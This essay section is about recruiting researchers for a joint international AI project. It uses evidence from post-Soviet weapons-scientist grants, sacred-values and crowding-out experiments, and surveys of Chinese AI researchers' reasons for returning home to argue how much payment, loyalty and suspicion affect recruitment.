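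The effect on the respondents worries me less than it might in a survey about pay alone, but it is real.

Scientists living partly on Western grants had an obvious reason not to tell interviewers that Iran appealed to them. Those without grants had a slight reason to say that it did, because the programmes existed for people who might leave. Both incentives would widen the gap between the two groups' answers even if no grant had changed anyone's plans.

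### How few of them went

Far more scientists said they would consider leaving than seem to have left, and the mass exodus that newspapers predicted in 1992 did not happen. In *Swords into Market Shares*, Schweitzer (2000) estimates that about 60,000 former Soviet weapons specialists had skills that a rogue state might want. If 21% of them had been willing to go, that would be 12,600 people. Schweitzer, the ISTC's first executive director, thinks that several hundred Russian researchers were probably working on longer contracts in countries of concern in 1996, and not all of them would have been weapons specialists.

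In *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon*, Shalkovskyi (2002) concluded from published sources that chemical and biological weapons experts left Russia only "to a very limited degree", though Iran and Syria did hire some. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that about 300 scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but that nobody knows how many went to countries of concern. It also says that Igor Domaradskij, a former director of one bioweapons institute, was so desperate for work in 1992 that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow.

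A survey question about moving abroad also misses scientists who sell knowledge without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a shift from emigration towards training foreign specialists at institutes in the former Soviet Union. In 1998 the Russian government closed one such course for Iranian students in St Petersburg on national security grounds. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and Arms Control Wonk's *Brain Drain* (2010) calls the problem's true extent "elusive".

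### Loyalty as a restraint

Ball's respondents generally said that Russia's national interests mattered more than their own. They also felt strongly responsible for how others used their research, and a majority approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. Such things are easy to say to an interviewer, and the averages don't show whether the most patriotic scientists were also the least willing to leave. But supporting limits on one's own profession at a time of very low pay is at least some evidence of loyalty.

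The offers that scientists turned down are better evidence. In the late 1990s Iranian recruiters were reportedly offering Russian biologists $5,000 a month, about a hundred times what many weapons experts earned. In the earlier model, someone earning $50 a month who refused that offer valued staying at more than $59,000 a year. Schweitzer also describes physicists in Moscow who were ready to repair video recorders for a living but said they had turned down approaches from the Middle East. He was a little surprised that their poverty had not made them more interested.

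These refusals are weaker evidence of loyalty than they seem, because a physicist who had accepted an offer was unlikely to say so, and most scientists probably never received one. Patriotism was also only one reason to refuse. Schweitzer mentions another, the weak state of biology in most of the countries to Russia's south, and a scientist who sold state secrets also risked prison. Fear of prison may matter more today, as Starost (2026) reports in *Their Minds Only Work Backward in Time* that treason charges are becoming more common in Russia.

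Loyalty also restrained scientists only from transfers that their government opposed. Schweitzer expected few people at sensitive laboratories to respond to foreign approaches without official permission, but he thought Moscow might give permission if the price was right. A patriotic scientist could then have gone to Iran with a clear conscience. Russia's position can also change. *Dimming Prospects for U.S.-Russia Nonproliferation Cooperation* (Dalton, Hibbs and colleagues, 2024) reports that Russia's cooperation with the United States on the nuclear risks from Iran and North Korea has been breaking down since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Loyal scientists might therefore now be more willing to share their expertise with those countries.

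### Did the grants relieve hardship, or help at the margin?

On one reading of the survey, scientists considered working in rogue states because they were poor, and grants worked by reducing their poverty. The grant programmes were based on this theory. Physics Today's *US Research Grants Are Critical to Former Soviet Weapons Scientists* describes their underlying purpose as giving the scientists enough to live on so that they would not "become desperate". Nuclear physicists in the focus groups for *From Crisis to Transition* still complained about low salaries, but foreign and Russian grants had made it possible to earn a decent living in science again.

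On the other reading, patriotism and other ties already kept most scientists at home, and grants changed the minds of a minority. This fits the numbers better, because three-quarters of the scientists without Western grants were unwilling to consider working in a rogue state. If grants caused the whole gap between scientists with and without them, they changed the answers of about 13 in every 100. That is a large effect, since it halves the number who would consider such work, but the other 87 would have given the same answer without the money.

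Poor scientists also had other ways to earn a living. Dezhina and Graham cite an estimate that for every scientist who emigrated, ten left science for other work inside Russia. Without the grants, some of the scientists who stayed in their laboratories would have become traders rather than weapons designers in Iran.

The programmes were nevertheless cheap enough to be worthwhile even if they changed few minds. Between 1994 and 2009 the ISTC gave grants to 73,152 scientists and allocated $836m, or about $11,400 per scientist. If the grants had the effect that the survey suggests, the ISTC spent about $88,000 for every scientist who stopped considering work for a rogue state. That is good value if even a few of those scientists would otherwise have helped to build a weapon.

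The environmental organisation Bellona (2008) reported that by 2008 very little nuclear know-how in hostile countries could be traced directly to Russia, and took this as a sign of success. But one would also expect little know-how to spread if most scientists were loyal. Russia's economy had recovered too, and American government auditors and many of the Russian scientists they interviewed thought the US money was no longer needed.

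Some critics thought the grants did harm. *Beyond Nunn-Lugar* (Sokolski and Riisager, 2002) includes a working group's report that lists poor monitoring among the concerns about American aid and warns that some of the aid could have helped maintain Russia's weapons capabilities. Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, later said that the ISTC's support for weapons institutes had probably undone whatever good it did (Lincoln Daily News, 2011). If he is right, the grants were popular with loyal scientists partly because they could take Western money and keep a Russian weapons institute running. Western governments could tolerate that because Russia already had the bomb. A joint AI project could not be as tolerant of paying people who were also helping a rival programme.

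### From hardship to abundance

The ISTC's $11,400 per scientist equalled 19 years' pay at $50 a month, although some of it would have gone on equipment and other costs. For an AI researcher who could earn the $1.0m a year assumed in the earlier model, 19 years' pay would be $19m. Even $19m would not have the same effect, because the Russian scientists needed money for food and rent, and a researcher who is already rich has no comparable need that a joint project could meet.

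The Russian scientists' home state was also failing to pay them, and at first it welcomed foreigners who offered to pay them instead. This changed once Russia had money again. In August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree to withdraw from the ISTC, without giving a reason. David Hoffman, a journalist who had reported on the weapons laboratories since 1992, suggested that Russia had come to see the centre as a humiliating reminder of its worst years. A government that can afford its own AI programme is more like Russia in 2010 than in 1992, because it can match a joint project's offers and has more reason to resent them.

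The most important difference, as in the earlier model, is that the feared destination for an AI researcher in a joint project is the home state itself, so loyalty raises the payment needed instead of lowering it. A researcher who gave the same patriotic answers as Ball's respondents would be among the most likely to return home, and might also approve if the home state forbade its experts to join the project.

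## Experiments on offering money against deeply held values

Psychologists and economists have directly tested how people react when money conflicts with something they value. The Western grants can't show this because they did not make Russian scientists choose between money and their country. In the experiments, researchers describe a deal in which people would give up something they value, tell a randomly chosen part of the sample that the deal also includes money, and compare the answers. Because that group is chosen at random, differences in ability or politics are unlikely to explain the result, though they might explain the result of Ball and Gerber's survey.

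In some of these experiments, offering money made people with a sacred value angrier about the deal. But those deals were hypothetical and concerned whole nations. The experiment most like an inclusion payment offered individuals real money from a foreign government, and more than half of those who would have refused a smaller sum seem to have accepted a larger one.

### How researchers identify a sacred value

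The usual test for a sacred value is a single question with four possible answers. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran’s nuclear program*, asked Iranians how they felt about their country ending its development of nuclear energy. Respondents could answer that this definitely needed to happen, that they did not object, that it was acceptable only if the benefits were great enough, or that it should not happen however great the benefits. Anyone who chose the last answer counted as holding a sacred value.

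Saying that no amount of money would be enough has no consequences for the respondent, and some people who say it may just have a very high price. Earlier laboratory experiments, mostly with North American students and unrealistic scenarios, found that people gave up supposedly sacred values fairly easily. Some psychologists therefore called such values "pseudosacred".

Adding money to a deal is a better test of whether people refuse it only because their price is high. Someone with a high price should like the deal at least as much with an extra billion dollars as without it. If support falls when money or a threat is added, which researchers call a backfire effect, a high price can't fully explain the refusal.

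There are several theories of why support might fall. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, suggest that people follow a moral rule against measuring a sacred commitment on the same scale as money, much as religions forbid mixing the sacred with the profane. If so, a bigger offer should cause more outrage. People might also take the money as a sign that the deal is worse than it looks, in which case better information might reassure them. Schnedler and Vanberg (2014) propose that people play "hard to get" because refusing may bring a higher reward. An employer could respond to that kind of refusal with a firm final offer.

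### Peace deals between Israelis and Palestinians

Ginges and colleagues surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Among the settlers, 46% said that the Jewish people could never give up part of the Land of Israel, whatever the benefit. Among the students, 54% held both Jerusalem and the refugees' right to return to their former homes as sacred values. More than 80% of the refugees held the right of return as a sacred value.

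Each respondent read one of three versions of a peace deal, chosen at random. One version asked their side for a painful compromise. Another added a practical benefit, usually money, and the third added a symbolic concession by the other side. The researchers ran two such experiments with each group.

| Respondents | What their side would give up or accept | Added benefit | Symbolic concession by the other side |
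|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first deal | Recognise the Jewish people's sacred right to Israel | Israel pays Palestine $1bn a year for 10 years | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for wrongs done to them |
| Students, second deal | Give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
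| Settlers, first deal | Give up 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1bn a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Settlers, second deal | Recognise the right of return as legitimate, without admitting refugees | Peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to the Land of Israel |
| Refugees, first deal | Give up the right of return | The US and EU pay Palestine $1bn a year for 100 years | Israel gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |
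| Refugees, second deal | Recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel, with refugees settling only in Palestine | Peace and prosperity, free of Israeli violence | Israel symbolically recognises the right of return |

The added benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition to the deal among students and settlers without a sacred value, but increased both among those with one. This pattern appeared in all four experiments with these two groups and is unlikely to be due to chance (one-tailed p-values of 0.0065 or less). Refugees with a sacred value also became more hostile. The increased hostility matches the case in the earlier pay model where each dollar of pay adds more than a dollar to the value of loyalty, so no payment works.

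The second deal offered to settlers promised peace and prosperity instead of money, and settlers with a sacred value reacted badly to it too. Perhaps people take offense at any practical benefit offered in exchange for a sacred value. If so, offering a researcher better colleagues and more computing power could offend as much as offering a salary. Alternatively, the settlers may not have believed the promise.

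### Iran's nuclear programme in 2009 and 2010

Jerusalem has been holy for many centuries, so Iran's much younger nuclear programme is a better guide to how people might come to feel about a national AI programme.

In *Emerging sacred values* (2009), Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues surveyed 75 Iranians online in English, recruiting them by asking participants to forward the link to people they knew. Only eight held Iran's nuclear programme as a sacred value. Half the sample read a deal in which Iran would give up the programme and the United States would drastically reduce its military aid to Israel. The other half read the same deal, except that the European Union would also pay Iran $40bn. Respondents then predicted how the Iranian people would react.

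Among the eight, those who read about the $40bn expected more anger (p = 0.0008) and less approval (p = 0.054). The other 67 gave similar answers whether or not they had read about the money.

The researchers defended their small sample by arguing that only a large effect can reach statistical significance with so few people. But a significant result from a tiny sample usually exaggerates the true effect. Here the difference in expected anger was 4.65 standard deviations, more than twice the height gap between the average man and woman. A political survey question is unlikely to have an effect that large.

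The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Iranian Nukes* (2010) also objected that more than half of the respondents would have accepted ending the programme for large enough benefits, and that the survey had not separated nuclear energy from nuclear weapons. An Iranian who considered only peaceful enrichment sacred might still accept money to give up a bomb.

The 2010 study was much larger, was in Farsi and had separate experiments on nuclear energy and nuclear weapons. In the energy experiment, 1,418 Iranians read about a deal in which Iran would give up its nuclear energy programme and Israel would give up its own. Some also read that the United Nations would give Iran $40bn, and others read that it would impose more sanctions if Iran refused. The money and the threat had similar effects, so Dehghani and colleagues combined those two groups and compared them with the people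 who read only the deal.

Fourteen percent of respondents (193 people) held nuclear energy as a sacred value. Among them, adding money or sanctions reduced approval (p = 0.041) and increased the anger they expected from other Iranians (p = 0.013). The approval result is weak because it comes from a one-tailed test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The anger result is two-tailed and more convincing. People with a sacred value also reacted differently from other respondents on both measures, and those comparisons do not depend on a one-tailed test.

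The effects were far smaller than in 2009. Assuming the sample was split evenly between the three versions, approval fell by about 0.28 standard deviations and expected anger rose by about 0.40. The 2009 figures were 1.96 and 4.65. There is probably a backfire effect in this group, but it is modest.

The other 86% did not react to the money or the threat. One reason may be that some of them already wanted the programme to end. The $40bn also came to only a little over $500 for each Iranian. Still, offering money did win over people without a sacred value in the West Bank and Gaza, whereas in Iran it gained nothing from most people and lost some goodwill among the rest.

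Another 579 Iranians answered the same questions about nuclear weapons. Seventy-five of them (13%) held the weapons as a sacred value, but money and sanctions did not make this group significantly more hostile. Dehghani and colleagues think nuclear energy is more closely tied to national sovereignty than weapons are, and respondents rated it higher as a matter of national value and religious duty. Iran's leaders had also defended only nuclear energy, and many clerics had declared the use of nuclear weapons forbidden.

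This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't establish that the two issues differ. With only 75 people, the weapons experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting effects as small as those in the energy experiment. A direct test of whether the backfire effect differed between energy and weapons gave p = 0.067 for anger and 0.55 for approval.

Ten percent of Iranians living abroad held sacred values about the nuclear programme, compared with 15% of those in Iran. These values were more common in rural provinces than in cities such as Tehran, and among more religious and nationalistic people. Emigrants may have cared less about the programme before they left, or living abroad may have weakened their attachment to it. In either case, researchers already working abroad are probably less likely than their compatriots at home to take offence at an inclusion payment.

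A home state can encourage such values within a few years. Iran's government compared the nuclear dispute to the struggle to nationalise the country's oil half a century earlier, and called the programme an inalienable right. A government that described its AI programme this way might make some of its researchers harder to recruit.

Dehghani and colleagues also noted that Iran had expanded its nuclear programme as sanctions increased. This is poor evidence for a backfire effect, because Iran might have expanded the programme anyway. In 2015 its government accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief, though it did not have to give up the programme.

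Atran, Ginges and the psychologist Douglas Medin co-wrote the 2007 study and both Iranian ones. A replication by researchers with no stake in the theory would be more convincing than another result from the same group.

### How payment can weaken a sense of duty

Economists have studied a related effect, crowding out, in which payment weakens a moral or civic motive. In the best-known example, from 1993, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee interviewed 305 residents of a Swiss area where the government was considering a nuclear waste site. At first, 50.8% said they would accept the site in their community. The researchers then asked the same people again, adding that parliament would pay every resident between about $2,200 and $6,500 a year, and agreement fell to 24.6%. Only one person who refused the first sum accepted a higher one.

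The usual interpretation is that many residents had been willing to do their duty but did not want to sell their consent. However, the Swiss study had no separate group that heard only about the site, and asking people the same question twice may itself have made some of them suspicious.

A German experiment avoided this problem and found a much smaller effect. Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, asked about 6,500 households how they would vote on a new overhead power line in their neighbourhood. Without compensation, 66.8% said they would vote for it. Support was 62.0% among households offered €100 a year, 61.4% among those offered €250 and 64.4% among those offered €500. Overall, offering money reduced support by about four percentage points, roughly a sixth of the fall in the Swiss study. Offering it to the community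 instead of the household made no significant difference.

Even this small effect may not hold among the people most likely to get a power line near their homes. When Simora and colleagues excluded city dwellers, who are unlikely to get one, none of the payments had a significant effect in either direction.

The German answers also suggest why people refuse. Only 10% of those who voted against the line said the compensation was too low, which is evidence against the theory that refusal is mainly a bargaining tactic, though a shrewd bargainer might not admit it. Another 37% took the offer as a sign that the line would do harm. In the Iranian studies, by contrast, controlling for how misleading people found the deal did not change the results, so money may backfire for different reasons in different disputes.

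Other studies of unwanted projects give mixed results on whether payment reduces opposition. *Public Attitudes Toward Siting a High‐Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* reports that offers of $1,000 to $5,000 a year for 20 years did not significantly reduce opposition among Nevada residents. Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues concluded from a randomised experiment that economic incentives could help overcome local opposition to nuclear waste. Simora and colleagues cite a study of 27 EU countries in which compensation for the community slightly increased acceptance of energy projects in most countries but reduced it in Germany.

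The size of the payment may explain some of the disagreement. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave Israeli students 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students who received no pay for correct answers got 28.4 right on average, those paid a tenth of a shekel per correct answer got 23.1, and those paid a whole shekel got 34.7. The German results may fit this pattern, since €500 did less damage than €250, but the difference between those two groups could easily be due to chance.

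In *A Fine Is a Price*, also from 2000, Gneezy and Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a fine of ten shekels for parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting apparently came to see lateness as something they could buy. A joint project that made researchers repay a bonus if they went home might have the same problem, because some could treat the repayment as the price of permission to leave.

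Reviews of this literature support crowding out as a real effect but not a general rule. A 1999 meta-analysis by Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments and found that people who expected a reward for an interesting task were less likely to continue with it once the reward stopped. Frey and Jegen reviewed evidence from many countries and parts of the economy and concluded that crowding out can outweigh the ordinary effect of a higher price "in specific cases".

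In a joint project, payment could crowd out motives that already favour what the payer wants. A researcher who joined because they believed in international cooperation, as Theodore Hall might have, could become less committed if the project treated their work as a purchase. Someone loyal to their home state has no such motive to lose, but the offer could backfire by strengthening that loyalty.

### Pakistani men and money from the US government

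Most of these experiments asked about hypothetical deals or local construction. In *Political Identity*, Bursztyn, Callen and colleagues (2020) offered real money from a foreign government to people who might dislike that government. In 2013 they invited 1,152 men in three Pakistani cities to complete a personality survey, then offered them a bonus of either 100 or 500 rupees if they ticked a box thanking the funder for its generosity. The funder was the US government for some men and a Pakistani university for others. A manual worker then earned about 400 to 500 rupees a day.

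When the choice was private, about 25% of the men refused 100 rupees rather than thank the US government, but only about 10% refused 500 rupees. Refusals of the university's money did not account for this result. The men who turned down the American money had more negative views of the US government but not of Japan's. In a second experiment, with 1,991 people around Lahore in 2015, 34% refused 100 rupees.

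These refusals are better evidence of conviction than a survey answer, because the men gave up real money and could expect no practical result from refusing. But they also suggest that most of the men had a price. If the two groups were alike, as they should be after random assignment, about 15 of every 25 men who would have refused the smaller sum would have accepted one five times as large. The 10% who refused the larger sum may have had a sacred value or just a price above a day's wage.

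Refusals fell by nearly ten percentage points when the men expected others in the room to see their choice, probably because they thought most people would take the money. Researchers whose colleagues all regarded joining a joint project as betrayal might instead feel pressure to refuse.

The thanks may have caused more offence than the money did. Every version of the form included them, so the experiment can't separate their effects. An employer could avoid that offence by paying a salary without asking for gratitude. But working for a rival state for years is a much bigger commitment than ticking a box, so some people who would take 500 rupees from it would still refuse the job.

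### Recognition and apology

Symbolic concessions worked better than money in the Israeli and Palestinian experiments. People with a sacred value were less angry about the deal when the other side gave up something it held sacred. The odds of intense anger and disgust roughly halved among the students, as did the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack among the refugees. Among the settlers, the odds of strong support for violence fell to a quarter.

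The concessions changed almost nothing in practice. Under the first settler deal, Israel already would not admit any refugees, so Palestinians could give up their claim to return without changing where anyone lived. Respondents also didn't think the concessions made the deal more likely to succeed. This makes it more plausible that they wanted the recognition for its own sake.

Statements by leaders suggest the same thing. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, told an interviewer in 2006, "let Israel apologize for our tragedy in 1948, and then we can talk". Atran and Axelrod, in *Reframing Sacred Values*, also interviewed leaders on both sides to compare their views with the public's. But a politician may demand an apology to delay talks, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the interviews.

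More recent evidence on compromise in general is encouraging. For *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (2025), Cavatorta, Groom and Sher surveyed 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis in spring 2022. Respondents ranked possible peace deals with eight components, such as borders, prisoners and water rights, each of which could change or stay as it was. Of the 256 possible combinations, both peoples on average preferred 55 to the existing situation.

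All 55 deals included Palestinian recognition of Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, the change Israelis valued most. The deal with the highest joint gains combined recognition with practical improvements to daily life, namely freedom of movement, access to holy sites and the release of prisoners. None of the eight components was a payment, but Cavatorta and colleagues cite research in Cyprus in which direct benefits such as money increased support for a settlement among both Greek and Turkish Cypriots.

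This study does not refute the work on sacred values. It omitted the refugees' right of return, which most of the refugees in 2007 had called non-negotiable. The statistical method also assumes that people can trade one component against another, and a population average can hide a minority who would reject every deal. A quarter of the Israelis and about 5% of the Palestinians preferred the existing situation to all eight deals they saw. The survey also predates the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza, which may have hardened opinion. Even in 2022, Israelis who had suffered from the conflict, or knew someone who had, found far fewer deals acceptable than other Israelis did.

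### From peace deals to job offers

A job offer differs from a peace deal in ways that should make money less offensive. The 2007 respondents judged whether their leaders should give up something that belonged to their whole people. A researcher who takes a job gives up only their own work for the home state, which their compatriots can continue. People are also used to receiving salaries, whereas few expect a foreign power to pay them for giving up their holy places. An ordinary salary will therefore probably cause less offence than a payment described as compensation for not going home, though none of these experiments compared the two.

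The number of researchers who would refuse on principle may be small, but it could vary greatly between countries and over time. The share of people who held sacred values ranged from about one in seven among Iranians to more than four in five among Palestinian refugees. Atran (2025) argues in *What Sustains Wars* that people who hold such values and feel fused with their group will resist even very rewarding ways out. His opening example is King Leonidas of Sparta, who supposedly turned down the rule of all Greece and died fighting the Persians. Like the story of Fuchs, this example shows that such people can exist, but not how many there are.

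Payment can increase recruitment even if it backfires strongly in a small group. Suppose 14 of every 100 researchers treat working for their home state as a sacred value, the same share that treated nuclear energy as one in Iran. In the worst case, all 14 would have joined without any mention of money, and all 14 refuse once it is mentioned. Payment would still increase recruitment if it persuaded more than 14 of the other 86, or about one in six. A larger offer was about that effective in Pakistan, but money persuaded nobody in Iran.

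Recruitment is only part of the problem. These experiments measured anger, stated support and refusal, which are all visible. A researcher loyal to their home country who wanted to pass it secrets would have good reason to hide any objection and accept the job, much as Fuchs kept his British salary while spying. An open refusal does less damage, because the person who refuses never gains access to the project.

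A project that pays should probably pay well, since the smallest payments did worst in several of these experiments. Threats probably won't work better than money, because sanctions and the $40bn offer had much the same effect on Iranians. The results on recognition suggest also offering something besides money, perhaps an acknowledgement of the home state's standing written into the project's terms.

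Suspicion may also make loyalties less negotiable. Pretus, Hamid and colleagues (2018), in *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism*, studied 38 young Moroccan men in Barcelona who had expressed willingness to support or engage in violence for jihadist causes. Half of them played an online ball game in which players with Spanish names almost never threw them the ball. Afterwards, these excluded men were more willing to fight and die for values they had previously been prepared to trade. The sample was small, the men held extreme views, and the researchers measured the effect straight after a two-minute game. But if exclusion has even a weak effect like this on researchers, a project that treats them as suspects could make its offers less attractive.

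None of these experiments involved AI researchers. A direct test would be to ask researchers whether they could ever accept a job that kept them from working for their home state, and then offer them a realistic post, randomly varying the salary, the funder and whether the offer included some recognition of their country. Detecting a fall in approval as small as the Iranian one would take about 400 people with a sacred value. If one in seven researchers held such a value, the experiment would need roughly 2,800 researchers, more than five times the 544 contributors named in the reports on DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2.

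## What AI researchers' answers, moves and job choices show

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment yet. But there are surveys on why Chinese scientists go home, several studies of where AI researchers work, and press reports that some of them refused job offers. The moves and refusals are evidence of revealed preference, meaning what people want as shown by their choices rather than their statements.

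Most of the leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked in the United States in 2019 were still there six years later. Those who return to China talk mainly about careers and family. They say less about salary and hardly mention their country, but very few people have asked them about it.

### Why returnees say they went home

The most detailed survey is in *Quest for Talents* (Fang, Ge and colleagues, 2025). Between January 2021 and February 2022, it questioned 110 people who had returned to China after living abroad and 92 Chinese people still abroad. Respondents rated fifteen reasons for working in China from 1 to 5, and the table gives the average ratings for twelve of them.

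| Reason for working in China | Returnees | Still abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Potential for career development | 4.54 | 3.25 |
| Low crime rate | 4.50 | 3.34 |
| Prosperous economy | 4.45 | 3.37 |
| Family reunion | 4.39 | 3.27 |
| Stable political environment | 4.39 | 3.16 |
| Personal income | 4.33 | 2.78 |
| Favourable talent policy | 4.28 | 2.91 |
| Gaining respect by working in China | 4.17 | 2.73 |
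| Chinese food | 4.09 | 3.19 |
| Investment opportunities or business partners | 4.08 | 2.37 |
| Traditional culture | 4.01 | 2.96 |
| A place to retire, or returning to the homeland | 3.91 | 2.52 |

Among returnees, career development ranked first of the fifteen factors and income tied for sixth. People still abroad rated income below Chinese food. Money may still matter to them, since a better career in a prosperous economy usually brings higher pay.

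Small differences in rank mean little, since the returnees agreed with nearly everything and, with 110 respondents, each average has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 to 0.2. The two columns are also hard to compare, because people abroad rated how important each reason was, while returnees rated how far they agreed with it. People who have already made a big decision tend to agree with a list of good reasons for it, so the returnees' higher ratings may not show the enthusiasm about China that Fang and colleagues infer from them.

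The sample is a poor match for the staff of an AI laboratory. The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts and WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, and asked them to refer others. Of the 92 returnees in the main analysis, 70% were women and fewer than a third were academics or researchers. The figures on willingness to return are also inconsistent. Fang and colleagues write that nearly 90% of the people abroad were willing to return, but a later part of their analysis includes 21 unwilling people, who would be at least 23% of those abroad.

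The biggest gap on loyalty is that none of the fifteen reasons was patriotism. The closest item combined returning to the homeland with finding a place to retire, and returnees rated it lowest. The average returnee was 32, so many may have been rating the retirement half.

### Family, and a laboratory of one's own

Family may matter more to students than careers do. Kim's *Coming Home* describes a 2024 survey of Chinese graduate students in American science and engineering programmes. Roughly equal numbers planned to stay and to return. Among those planning to return, 41% gave family reunification as their main reason, the most common answer.

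Kim attributes this partly to the one-child policy, which China enforced from 1980 to 2015. It produced about 150 million only children, the oldest of whom now have ageing parents and no siblings to share the care. The explanation is plausible, but Kim doesn't test it by comparing only children with people who have siblings. If ageing parents were the main cause, older emigrants might be more willing to go home. Fang and colleagues found that they were less willing, perhaps because many have children and houses abroad by then.

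The most relevant interviews come from The Economist, which in 2026 spoke to early-career Chinese-born AI researchers who had recently moved home from America or gone back and forth. Some still thought America had the stronger research environment, and some complained of fierce competition and long hours at Chinese companies. But they said a strong job market, interesting opportunities and being near their families outweighed these drawbacks.

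For academics, a better career often means running a laboratory sooner. Huxiu's *全世界的年轻人，想去哪里做研究？* (2026), a Chinese article on where young scientists want to work, reports that a 30-year-old postdoctoral researcher mainly worries about when they will get their own laboratory, whether their funding and visa are secure, whether their partner can find work and what they can fall back on if things go wrong. It also reports that recruits to the youth branch of the Thousand Talents Plan, a Chinese government programme, returned to China because they could have a laboratory, a team and funding earlier. These cost money but are not salary, so a survey that asks only about "personal income" will understate what an employer can achieve by spending.

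### Yang Zhilin's decision

Yang Zhilin, the founder of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went home to start a business. He finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, in four years instead of the usual six or so. Apple wanted to hire him, he had interned at Google and Meta, and he could have gone to Stanford or MIT for a postdoc, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). His supervisor, Russ Salakhutdinov, recalled Yang saying that if he did not at least try to start a company, he "would regret it for the rest of his life."

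The Straits Times implies that Yang went back to China straight after his doctorate. Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) dates his return to 2023, the year he founded Moonshot. The company has since raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download.

Yang's wish to start a company does not explain why he chose China over California. Language, contacts, family, patriotism and the chance to make a fortune in a market with fewer American competitors could all have played a part. His supervisor's account mentions none of these, and it is second-hand. A higher salary from Apple would probably not have changed his mind, since he did not want to be an employee. An offer to finance his company in America might have been more persuasive, but he seems not to have received one.

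### Suspicion as a reason to leave

Many Chinese scientists in America feel under suspicion. In a survey of 1,304 US-based scientists of Chinese descent that Kim cites, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had considered leaving the country. Fang and colleagues report further results from what appears to be the same survey. Among scientists who had held federal grants, 45% preferred not to apply again because they feared legal trouble over mistakes in the paperwork. The most common worries were government investigations of Chinese researchers (67%) and anti-Asian hatred and violence (65%).

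Sheehan and Zhuang heard similar accounts from Chinese engineers and researchers, several of whom said customs officers had confiscated and searched their electronic devices. *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that some returnees gave possibly biased enforcement of espionage laws as a reason for leaving. The collapsed prosecutions of Chinese academics evidently frightened many people besides the defendants. More recently, Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to China. The Economist reports that some Chinese researchers at American AI meetings feel they have to explain that they are not spies.

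It is harder to establish how many people left because of this. Frightened scientists are more likely to answer a survey about fear, and considering a move takes no commitment, as the answers of Russian weapons scientists showed. Kim reports that departures of scientists of Chinese descent accelerated by 75% after the Justice Department started the China Initiative in 2018, but the pandemic began less than two years later and also disrupted many lives. Chinese students who had experienced discrimination on campus were 4.6 times more likely to plan to return, but some may have decided to leave first and become more alert to discrimination afterwards.

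Even so, suspicion very probably drives some researchers out, since returnees name it as their reason and so many others say they have considered leaving. A government that investigates researchers to stop them from transferring expertise covertly may therefore cause some to return home and take their expertise with them.

### A rough ranking, with patriotism missing

Career prospects are probably the most important reason overall, with family a close second. Among people living in the United States, hostility comes next. It makes many of them consider leaving and is the deciding factor for some. Salary ranks somewhere in the middle, although research funding matters more to academics than the survey ratings for income suggest. Starting a company is decisive for a few people, who can have an outsized effect.

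This ranking omits patriotism because the available surveys did not measure it properly. Researchers' public statements about it are not much help, because the rewards for expressing patriotism differ so much between the two countries.

Scientists who return to China have good reason to sound patriotic. According to *China in Transition*, an article from the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, China recruits with money and with appeals to cultural identity, social status and the chance to take part in national development. Applicants to recruitment programmes will naturally repeat that language, much as Linwei Ding did in his application to a Shanghai district. A scientist who returned for a larger laboratory has no reason not to tell a local newspaper that he came to serve the motherland.

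In the United States, a researcher who admits to feeling a strong duty to China could lose a job, a visa or a security clearance. A Chinese engineer at an American company who feels that duty will probably keep quiet about it or talk about ageing parents instead. Returnees who want to go on working with Americans may also play down their patriotism to foreign journalists, even when speaking from Beijing.

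Nobody seems to have measured how far these pressures distort AI researchers' answers. A survey method designed for sensitive questions might help. Half the respondents would see four ordinary reasons for moving, and the other half would see the same four plus "I wanted to serve my country." Respondents would say only how many reasons apply. If the averages were 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of people would hold the extra reason, and none of them would have had to admit it individually.

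### How many went home

Sheehan and Zhuang tracked 100 leading researchers with Chinese undergraduate degrees who were working or studying at American institutions in 2019. All had published that year at NeurIPS, a top AI conference. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

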